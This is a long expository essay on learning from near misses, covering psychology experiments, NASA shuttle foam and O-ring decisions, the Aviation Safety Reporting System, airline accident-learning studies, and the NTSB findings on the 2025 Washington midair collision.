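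This evidence has a weakness, though. When an experimenter gives people a probability and later asks them what it is, many will repeat the number whether or not they believe it. Someone who reads that a storm has a certain chance of flooding a house, and then that the house stayed dry through several storms, might reasonably wonder whether the stated chance applies to that house. They could act on that doubt without reporting it. A better experiment would give participants no official probability, let them estimate one from a record of events, and have them bet money on the outcome.

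### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

If the trouble comes from how people feel about a near miss, describing the same event differently might change what they do. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* by distinguishing between resilient and vulnerable near misses. People see a resilient near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and so as a sign of strength, while they see a vulnerable one as a disaster that almost happened, and so as a sign of weakness.

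The 2002 foam strike on Atlantis could be read as a success, because the mission went perfectly well even though the largest piece of foam yet seen had hit a booster. But the foam was big enough to gouge the booster, and it came off a part of the tank from which a piece could also hit the orbiter. Describing the strike that way is just as accurate, and gives managers much more reason to delay the next launch. NASA's managers settled on something close to the first reading. They had also done so before Atlantis. During the Challenger investigation, the head of the shuttle programme cited earlier foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed its risks.

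Tinsley and colleagues tested the two versions with hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards. In each case, people told about a resilient near miss underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Those told about a vulnerable near miss took precautions more often, but only about as often as people given no near-miss information.

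That last comparison is disappointing for anyone who hopes to use close calls as warnings. A safety manager who describes an incident in its most alarming light may only cancel out the comfort people would otherwise have drawn from it, leaving them no more cautious than if they had never heard about it. A near miss can still provide information about what broke and why, even if it doesn't make people more cautious. An engineer who learns that a seal leaks in cold weather can fix it without feeling any more frightened.

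In *Close encounters*, a summary of the research for disaster planners, Dillon suggests adding a story to the statistics. People with the same facts about costs and probabilities will react differently depending on the close calls they remember. Information about the harm an event could have caused counteracts the reassurance of a near miss. Dillon thinks the memory of a near miss changes how dangerous the consequences seem rather than how likely people think the event is.

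Sundali and colleagues describe a roulette experiment by Wohl and Enzle in which participants who barely avoided a big loss felt luckier than those who barely missed a win, and bet significantly more in the next game. In their own study, Sundali and colleagues analysed 401 spins and about 36 players at a real casino to see whether players went on to bet on numbers close to the one that had just won. Some did so more often and others less often. These were near wins rather than near disasters, so the study offers little direct evidence about safety, but it is a reason not to expect everyone to respond to luck in the same way.

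People who live near real hazards don't respond uniformly either. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996, when some evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, before Hurricane Fran threatened it later that year. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions about Fran. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents considered themselves at lower risk after the fire than before, but said they intended to take more of nine measures to protect their homes.

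The residents may have been right both to see less risk and to plan more precautions, although in the laboratory studies perceived risk and precautions fell together. A fire that has burned the nearby hillside leaves less to burn next year, and it also teaches people which precautions would have helped. Intending to take precautions is also easier than taking them. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, points out that the evidence on farmers is divided. Some studies found that farmers became more cautious after a close call, while others found that they expected less chance of a severe injury and felt more in control.

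### When reassurance is rational

Some reassurance after a near miss is justified. If engineers don't know whether a kind of damage is dangerous, a shuttle surviving it is some evidence that it isn't.

Suppose that a certain kind of damage destroys a shuttle either 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000, and that engineers at first think the two rates equally likely. Their average estimate of the risk, given that damage occurs, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0505. Then a shuttle with the damage returns safely, which would happen 90% of the time at the higher rate and 99.9% of the time at the lower one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, the chance that the higher rate is correct is now 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47.4%. The average estimate falls to 0.0479.

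So surviving once should reassure the engineers only very slightly, because the shuttle would survive even a dangerous kind of damage nine times in ten. Surviving four events, the number of bipod losses that NASA had noticed before Columbia's last flight, would lower the estimate only to 0.0403.

The engineers also learn from the same event that the damage occurs. Suppose they had expected it once in 100 flights and now expect it once in 10.

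| | Before the event | After one survived event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the damage is the more dangerous kind | 50% | 47.4% |
| Risk of losing the shuttle if damage occurs | 0.0505 | 0.0479 |
| Expected frequency of damage | 1 flight in 100 | 1 flight in 10 |
| Risk of losing the shuttle on any one flight | about 1 in 1,980 | about 1 in 209 |

The risk per flight has risen about nine and a half times, even though the shuttle survived the damage and the engineers correctly concluded that such damage is a little less deadly than they feared. If damage kept occurring on one flight in ten, they would need to see the shuttle survive 31 such events before the risk fell below its starting point.

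How much the expected frequency should rise depends on how much evidence supported the original estimate. A rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 is correct if that estimate was worth about ten flights of experience. The engineers would have expected a tenth of an event in those ten flights, and adding one flight with one event gives 1.1 events in 11 flights, or 1 in 10. If the estimate had rested on the equivalent of 1,000 flights, they would have expected ten events. One more would hardly change the estimate, and the risk per flight would rise by about 4%. The overall risk would fall only if the estimate rested on more than about 1,800 flights, and the shuttle had made 113 by the time NASA lost Columbia.

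This calculation assumes the engineers observe only survival, but they can also inspect the damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a survived event leaves scorched putty one time in five if the damage is the dangerous kind and one time in fifty if it is the mild kind. Finding scorched putty would then raise the chance that the damage is the dangerous kind to 90%, and the estimated risk given damage from 0.0505 to about 0.09. The engineers should then be more worried about the joint than they were before launch, even though the shuttle returned safely. In January 1985 they had evidence of this kind and at first treated it as a strong signal, but after later analysis they treated it as a weak one.

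Ordinary foam strikes are a harder case because NASA had more reason to be confident about them. Debris had damaged the orbiter on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents in the tiles, so nobody learned anything new about how often it happened. A hundred safe returns practically rule out a 1 in 10 chance of losing the shuttle to such a strike. They are much weaker evidence against a 1 in 100 chance, because a programme facing that risk on every flight would still complete 100 flights without a loss about 37% of the time. The returns were also evidence mainly about small pieces hitting tiles, and provided very little evidence about a large piece hitting the front edge of a wing, which NASA had never tested. Managers had reason to be somewhat reassured about the kinds of strike the shuttle had already survived, but they extended that reassurance to a different kind.

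The same reasoning applies to the experiments. If participants treat the risk they are given as uncertain, a near miss is relevant evidence and they may be right to lower their estimate. If they treat it as settled, the figure already accounts for near misses, and they should drive the rover no further than the other group. Dillon and Tinsley's participants did not clearly lower the probability, which counts against the rational explanation. This isn't conclusive, because people may not report the probability they actually use, but anyone defending the participants has to assume that they privately distrusted the figures.

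### From one person to an organization

The experiments provide good evidence that hearing about a harmless outcome can make an individual bolder, at least in a scenario and for a short time. But organizations decide differently. Before each launch, NASA held a formal review in which people from many offices examined the open problems and signed their names. Dillon writes that research on how near misses affect group decisions is still a logical next step. We don't yet know which view prevails when some members of a group remember a near miss as a lucky escape and others remember it as a sign that the vehicle was sturdy.

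In the rover studies, people felt safer while the stated probability stayed about the same. At NASA the official assessment changed too, when managers put the O-ring joint in a less severe category and stopped treating a bipod foam loss as an anomaly. Later managers can rely on an assessment on file even if they never felt the original relief. The report that explained away the 1992 foam damage came up again ten years later, at the review where managers decided to keep flying after the strike on Atlantis.

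Reviews and files could also help an organization recognize a danger instead of accepting it. A review board can compare ten years of scorched joints to see whether the damage is getting worse, which an engineer looking at one joint cannot do. A rule could require a new analysis whenever damage exceeds anything seen before, or forbid another flight until somebody has found the cause. NASA had roughly this kind of rule for anomalies, but managers got around it in 2002 by classifying the foam loss differently.

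Leaders seem to have some influence over whether people notice near misses. A study of NASA's safety climate, by a group that included Dillon, Tinsley and the management scholar Peter Madsen, found that people recognised near misses more often when leaders stressed the importance of the project and stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. According to Design World, Madsen says that people find it hard to see an event as a near miss when nothing overtly bad came of it. The finding is encouraging, but noticing more near misses is only a first step, as the case of Atlantis shows, where NASA noticed the foam within days.

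The researchers have sometimes made a much broader claim. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes an article of theirs reporting that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they had studied, and that people had ignored or misread most of them. Tinsley has since written, more cautiously, that many man-made disasters, and perhaps most, follow near misses. Both claims could be true even if near misses are rather poor warnings. Anyone who searches the files after a disaster will nearly always find an earlier oddity, particularly in an organization that records hundreds of them. If a shuttle programme had 200 recurring faults and two of them each eventually destroyed a shuttle, near misses would have preceded every disaster, but 99% of the faults would never have led to one.

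Researchers would also have to follow organizations that had near misses but no disaster to find out how much organizations lose by misreading near misses. Two lost shuttles are far too few for that, but airlines have kept records of near misses for decades. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley later used those records to test whether whole companies had fewer accidents after their near misses.

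## What US airlines learned from accidents and near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for passing such a warning to other airlines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Secret is safe* adds that United had reported the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

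### A reporting system outside the regulator

In May 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting incidents and promised to waive discipline in most cases. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many people in aviation were still wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could punish them. So the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to discipline pilots, and it wanted data on human error for its own research. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Reynard later directed, opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA runs it.

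Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means that the FAA won't use a report as evidence against anyone. Under the rules published by the FAA, it may not seek, and NASA may not release to it, anything that could identify the people involved. "Transactional immunity" means that somebody who files a report escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person

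- broke the rule by accident,
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence,
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years, and
- can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA narrowed this waiver in 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard thought the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He believed a reporting system needed use immunity but not transactional immunity. Reports of accidents and crimes get neither protection, and NASA forwards them to investigators with the names attached.

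These rules largely remove the fear of blame that keeps people quiet about mistakes. They probably also affect what people report, because a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has more to gain from filing than one who has only noticed a confusing sign.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically retired or experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. They group it with any other reports of the same event and choose some reports for fuller study, for which an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details. The analysts record what contributed to the event and, Reynard adds, what stopped it from becoming an accident. They remove all names, return the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. They are not allowed to check the account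 with anyone else, so the database contains what reporters believed had happened.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but can't order them to make changes. In 2023, after one alert, the FAA found that two charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions, and said it expected to have them corrected by October. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of the taxiways.

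The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also credits it with considerable influence on the 1981 rule against distracting activities in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had prevented accidents, but conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. The number of reports is not much help in measuring safety either, because it also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

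### How investigators choose what to worry about

Airlines also collect reports from their own staff. In a London School of Economics magazine, Carl Macrae writes that a medium-sized or large airline may receive tens of thousands a year. Many concern ordinary mishaps, such as a missing tool in the hangar, a wrong number in a flight computer or confusion over a radio call sign. A few may point to problems that could lead to the loss of an aircraft, and investigators have to decide which ones.

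Macrae studied how they do this through fieldwork at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in Britain and Australia. John Downer, who reviewed the resulting book, *Close Calls*, for an LSE blog, explains that the task is difficult because some near misses are hard to notice. The danger was obvious in 1989, when a Boeing 747 came within a few feet of a hotel near Heathrow. But a controller who almost confuses two call signs may come just as close to a disaster without noticing or leaving any trace.

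Airlines have formal methods for ranking events by their severity, frequency and likely consequences. Macrae found that investigators were deeply sceptical of these rankings in their daily work. They relied more on judging how well people in the part of the airline where an event happened understood and controlled what they were doing. Suppose a pilot enters the wrong weight in the flight computer and a colleague corrects it before takeoff. The error did no harm, and nobody can say how often it would lead to a crash. But an investigator can find out whether the colleague was following a check that always catches this error or just happened to look at the screen.

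Macrae writes that when investigators find a gap in the airline's knowledge, they deliberately make it bigger. They treat doubt as a sign of a possible hidden risk and take their questions to front-line staff and senior managers, who then have to examine their own procedures. A familiar event can therefore be as worrying as a strange one. Foam strikes on the space shuttle were familiar, but nobody had properly explained them, and that alone would have given these investigators a reason to keep asking.

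Macrae's research describes how skilled investigators decide which reports to pursue, but it can't show how often they decide correctly. If an investigator sets aside a thousand reports and no accident follows, the decisions may have been sound or the airline may have been lucky.

### Varied causes and repeated ones

Researchers need records that identify airlines to find out whether those airlines become safer. NASA removes company names from its reports. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan instead used the database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. The 310 airlines they studied had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident was a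 lesser event that affected or could have affected safety.

They wanted to know whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes or from events with similar ones. Two coders read the NTSB reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. The researchers then measured variety with a standard index:

Diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i, and Σ means the sum over all categories. An accident with a single cause scores zero. One with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10, because its three causes fall into three categories rather than two.

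In a 1995 Delta accident with one cause, turbulence seriously injured a flight attendant who had not sat down when told to. A 1997 Southwest accident had six causes. An engine sucked in birds, the pilot aborted the takeoff improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline had also failed to train all its crew members to work together.

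Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. The researchers measured variety both within single events and across all of an airline's events over three years. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines) in variety within events was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across events with 1.66 fewer. These are large differences, since the average rate was about four. Repeated events with the same cause helped much less, reducing later events of that kind only when each earlier event had a single cause.

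Haunschild and Sullivan think variety makes an airline look for deeper causes. An executive told them about two accidents within a year at one airline. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. After either accident alone, the airline could have just blamed somebody. By comparing the accidents, it discovered that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

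The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. After more varied events, airlines had fewer errors by pilots, flight attendants, ground crews and mechanics, but not by passengers or air traffic controllers. This pattern would be expected if the airline itself had changed. But individual pilots might have learned from the variety, or investigators might have become less inclined to blame pilots. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that they can't fully rule out either.

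Variety across events is also hard to distinguish from the number of events. An airline with more events has more chances to encounter different causes, and the two measures were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When the researchers added variety across events to their model, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect. Variety may be what matters, or the two measures may be too closely correlated to separate their effects. The result for variety within events is less exposed to this problem, because its correlation with the number of events was 0.58. But the more time the NTSB spends on an accident, the more causes it is likely to find and the better its advice is likely to be, so airlines might have learned from thorough investigations rather than from varied causes.

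### Airlines with one type of plane and airlines with many

The benefit of varied causes differed among airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan called airlines with few types of aircraft specialists and those with many types generalists. The distinction was not simply one of size, since Southwest was large but flew only one type, while America West was a relatively small generalist.

Specialists had fewer accidents and incidents after events with varied causes, but generalists did not. When the researchers divided the airlines in other ways, the large major carriers were the only group that showed no benefit. Generalists improved as the industry as a whole gained experience, while specialists did not. Specialists also had more room to improve, averaging 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.82 for generalists.

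The researchers' explanation is that a generalist airline is already a complicated organization. It has more departments and layers of management, so people in one part may not know what has gone wrong in another. Internal politics can also distort an investigation. An accident with many causes adds more information when the airline is already struggling to handle what it has. A specialist has fewer people between the hangar staff and the managers who can change a rule. However, generalists often have departments that study data from the whole industry, and regulators may put more pressure on them to respond to accidents elsewhere.

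This is sensible, but the evidence for the second half is weak. The researchers measured industry experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown. That total rises every year, as do the quality of equipment and the number of safety rules, so generalists could have improved without studying anyone else's accidents. A simpler explanation for the difference in variety may also be that generalists already had as much variety as they could use. They scored an average of 3.63 for variety across events, while specialists scored only 0.69.

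Specialists whose past events had been more severe had fewer events later, while generalists whose past events had been more severe had more. The result for specialists resembles the finding that launch organizations learned more from large failures. Which failures an airline learns most from may therefore depend on whether it is a specialist or a generalist.

### Near misses with and without obvious danger

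Haunschild and Sullivan asked how the causes of past events affected learning. Madsen and colleagues asked whether airlines learn from near misses as well as from accidents. They analyzed records from 1990 to 2007 using a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method suited to counts of rare events.

Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger. This roughly fits the laboratory studies, in which people often felt reassured by a harmless outcome.

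The result for other airlines' accidents is useful because regression to the mean can't easily explain it. A competitor's crash doesn't mean that the airline itself has had a bad year. But the FAA may respond to the crash by tightening the rules for everyone, and the airline would then improve because it had to.

The contrast between the two kinds of near miss also makes better reporting an unlikely explanation for the pattern Madsen and colleagues found. Better reporting can look like learning if maintenance improves at the same time. This effect should be at least as strong for harmless-looking events as for fires, because staff can more easily leave a harmless-looking event unreported. But they found no improvement after harmless-looking events.

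Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for learning. The near miss had to fit a category that the industry recognized, and people had to know that events in that category had caused accidents before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) mentions fire on board and ice on the wings as dangers that airlines took seriously, and an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have stopped as one they tended to overlook. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists other events from the study, including

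- faulty cockpit displays,
- poor handling while slowing down after landing,
- congestion on taxiways,
- false alarms, and
- a crew member becoming incapacitated.

Most of these would hardly worry a passenger, although the last one certainly would.

Madsen and colleagues call Southwest Flight 1455 a clear example of the normalization of deviance. On March 5, 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach, known as a "slam dunk", to a fairly short runway at Burbank, California. This kind of approach had worked before, but this time the plane crashed through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

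### Whether harmless-looking events have less to teach

Airlines may have had good reason to ignore some of these events. Madsen cites research in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have 680 to investigate every day. If it can study only a few, it makes sense to start with the kinds of events that have already killed people.

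Even if an airline learns well from events that rarely lead to accidents, the benefit is also hard to detect statistically, because preventing those events barely changes the accident rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that obviously dangerous kinds of event lead to 60% of accidents and harmless-looking kinds to 4%. Halving the obvious dangers would cut accidents by 30%, but halving the others would cut them by only 2%. If a researcher compared airlines that made one of these improvements with an equally large group that made neither, the group without improvements would need roughly 70 accidents to distinguish a 30% drop from chance, and roughly 19,000 for a 2% drop. Haunschild and Sullivan's sample had only 1,346 accidents and incidents in 15 years.

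So the regression would give the same result for an airline that ignores harmless-looking events as for one that studies them carefully and fixes something that seldom matters. It supports the claim that airlines do not improve after such events only if improving means lowering their accident rates. It does not show whether they are missing valuable lessons.

Even a careful count of close calls can be hard to interpret. For a month, surveillance systems at four airports recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but no aircraft collided on the taxiways.

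| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds of collision | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Georgetown University researchers reported that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, and asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous or its staff were more skilful at moving aircraft close together. Per interaction, however, Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower. The 31% presumably comes from dividing by something else, such as the number of flights, so the choice of denominator can reverse the comparison regardless of skill. Minneapolis had only six events, so the difference per interaction could easily be chance.

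Minor events aren't always a good proxy for serious ones either. A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission or by mistake. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the most severe incursions in the United States rose by 44% that year while the total fell slightly. Severe incursions are rare, so their number can change a good deal by chance, but an airport manager watching only the total would have seen a small improvement.

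Still, a serious weakness in the case for ignoring harmless-looking events is that people learn which events are dangerous mainly from past accidents, so a new danger looks harmless until it kills somebody. An airline that investigates only known dangers will also see less of the variety that seemed to help in Haunschild and Sullivan's study. And the lesson may come from many reports together rather than from a single one. Reynard writes that his staff had dismissed many reports as probably trivial, later realised that such reports could point to an important underlying problem, and eventually gave up trying to define a trivial report.

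This is a reason to investigate some harmless-looking events, but not all. An airline could study a small random sample each month, along with any type of event that suddenly becomes more common. Like Macrae's investigators, it could also choose events that nobody can explain, even if they have never caused an accident.

Finding out how much airlines can learn from these events would take different data. Researchers would need to start with a particular kind of event, record what each airline changed in response, and then count only the accidents that the change could have prevented. For steep, fast landings, they could compare airlines that stopped the practice with airlines that tolerated it, and see which had more planes run off the end of the runway. Working backwards from an accident, such as the 2025 midair collision at Washington, would leave out similar events that didn't end in an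 accident.

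## The close calls before the 2025 midair collision at Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that the jet was in sight, but was probably looking at a different plane.

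Controllers at the airport had known about the danger for years. After a near miss in 2013, they proposed moving the helicopter route away from where it happened, according to the NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

### A helicopter route under a landing path

The Black Hawk and the plane collided at 278 feet. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. Planes landing on runway 33 crossed the same bank. The NTSB calculated that a plane on the normal glide path would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the shoreline, and closer if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. The Black Hawk's altimeters probably read about 100 feet low, because several small errors, each within the permitted limits, had added up. A crew that believed it was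 at the ceiling could therefore already be in the path of a landing plane.

FAA staff testified that the agency had not designed the routes to keep helicopters and planes apart, but most of the Army pilots interviewed thought it had. One of them had flown Route 4 about 200 times, had met planes landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times, and estimated that those planes crossed the riverbank at 500 or 600 feet. Each time he approached the crossing with a plane coming in, the tower had told him to wait, so his safe record was due to the controllers and not to the altitude gap he imagined.

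The FAA first published the route chart in 1986, on the NTSB's recommendation, in response to a near miss. Controllers had cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time, and the 727's captain abandoned the takeoff and stopped about 130 feet from the river. The basic layout of the routes hardly changed after 1986, although the number of airline flights grew. FAA rules required a review of the chart every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review.

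### What the databases held

After the collision, the NTSB asked for data from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme that pools safety data from airlines and government. The data included 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial plane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That is about 390 a month, or 1.6% of commercial flights in and out. In 85 cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

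Most of the 15,214 events, the figure news reports often quoted, were probably not near misses in the sense of a disaster avoided by luck. The total would include a helicopter flying properly at 200 feet while an airliner passed half a mile away at 550 feet. The radar data also don't show whether the pilots could see each other. The total is better evidence of how often safety depended on pilots seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more likely to have been real near misses.

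Several other databases held records of close calls near the airport, and some events probably appear in more than one.

| Record | Period | Close calls between helicopters and planes | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data in the FAA's risk-screening software | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214, of which 85 were very close | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Radar data in the FAA's traffic-performance system | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 within 500 feet, on two routes | FAA air traffic staff |
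| Cockpit commands to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines (their own data), ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines (their own data), ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| FAA near midair collision database | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30, including some without helicopters | Public |
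| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

(It is a coincidence that the number 85 appears twice.)

The written reports were easy to miss. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace in those 11 years, and about one in 1,900 described a close call with a helicopter. The FAA also stopped adding to its public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

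Helicopter crews knew the least about the close calls. Military helicopters made 79% of the flights on these routes close to the airport, but the Army took no part in ASIAS and its pilots had filed no near-miss reports from the area. A helicopter could set off a collision alarm in an airliner without the helicopter's crew ever finding out. When one helicopter operator learned during the investigation that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that some operators lacked information rather than the willingness to act on it.

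### Data that nobody analysed

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "the data was there" but nobody had analysed it effectively enough to see the risk, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025).

The NTSB's findings support him on several points. The FAA had radar data showing how close helicopters came to planes and how often they flew too high, but had not used the data to track either. It had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not compare airports or years. In 2022 it introduced a process for studying groups of risky encounters, then withdrew the process after three months for revision.

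The Army knew even less about its own helicopter flights. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the maximum altitude at least once. The Army had no programme for collecting such data from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had refused to pay for it. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade responsible for these flights had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

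### Reviews that found nothing wrong

The FAA's risk-screening software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 and sent them to quality reviewers, who classified none of them as near midair collisions. The NTSB found that these reviews were subjective and mostly concerned with whether anyone had broken a rule. Under "visual separation", a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and the two may then legally pass very close together. A reviewer looking for violations could therefore repeatedly approve close encounters.

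Comparisons with other airports were also reassuring. Between February 2020 and February 2025, pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 automatic commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But the cockpit system does not give these commands to a descending plane below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms near the ground. It could not have given one where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The FAA's monitoring did not identify the airport as unusually risky either, and an FAA official testified that it had missed the dangers of mixing helicopters with airliners there. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and alarm data and found no heightened risk of hitting a helicopter.

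The NTSB's findings about the FAA mostly describe reviews that never assessed whether this route and this approach were safe together, whereas space shuttle managers gave reasons for tolerating particular damage.

The behavior of the pilots and controllers more closely resembles the shuttle case. One pilot told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thought the instructor pilot on the Black Hawk had probably developed the same habit, and described the spread of such shortcuts as normalization of deviance. Controllers had also grown used to alarms. In the half hour before the collision, the tower's conflict alert sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. By one estimate, more than 80% of such alerts are false or unhelpful, so a controller has good reason not to treat each one as an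 emergency.

### Controllers who asked for changes

The tower's controllers had worried about the area where the collision later happened. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group and formally proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295. They raised the idea again in later years. One member of the group recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". Another knew of no response from the tower's manager.

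In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, based on encounters that the FAA's software had flagged. It wanted to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more careful. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office rejected the idea because "hotspot" was a term for dangerous places on the ground and the chart's specification did not allow for one in the air. The same set of proposals included new boundaries for helicopter zones, intended to reduce noise, which the FAA adopted.

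The working group was informal and had no power to change a chart. The tower's manager could propose a new route, but only a regional director could approve it. The NTSB criticised the FAA for failing to act on the group's recommendations, but it couldn't obtain any documents about the requests to move Route 4. The evidence for those requests is what controllers remembered after the collision, which killed 67 people. The evidence for the hotspot request is better, since the manager of the charting office confirmed receiving it.

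Accounts also conflict on how freely people at the tower could speak. A former quality control specialist, who worked there from 2018 to January 2022, told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising safety problems. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust", and controllers said they were comfortable filing reports. Both accounts could be partly true, because a controller can confidentially report one mistake without challenging how managers run the tower.

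All three explanations therefore fit part of the record. The Army had hardly any data to analyse, the FAA's reviewers examined encounters without recognising the risk, and the controllers recognised it but couldn't move the route. The controllers' case is the most troubling because it means better analysis might not have been enough. They found the dangerous crossing without a count of 15,214 encounters, though such a count might still have helped them, since a manager would find it harder to ignore than an informal group's worries.

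The warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. The controllers proposed three hotspots, and the FAA's radar data show encounters clustering in several places, including north and south of the airport. Nobody could have known in 2022 where a collision would happen, but the FAA could have marked all three hotspots on a chart without knowing that. Moving the route was harder because police and medical helicopters needed another way through, yet the FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts about six weeks after the accident.

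### What has changed

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. In March 2025 the NTSB called the existing arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and urged the FAA to close that part of Route 4 whenever planes were using runway 33 in either direction. The FAA removed the section altogether. By January 2026 it had also eliminated the rest of Route 4 and all of Route 6, created a new path with a defined width, and moved several helicopter zones away from the airport's traffic. It added caution areas to the chart, which is close to what the controllers had asked for in 2022.

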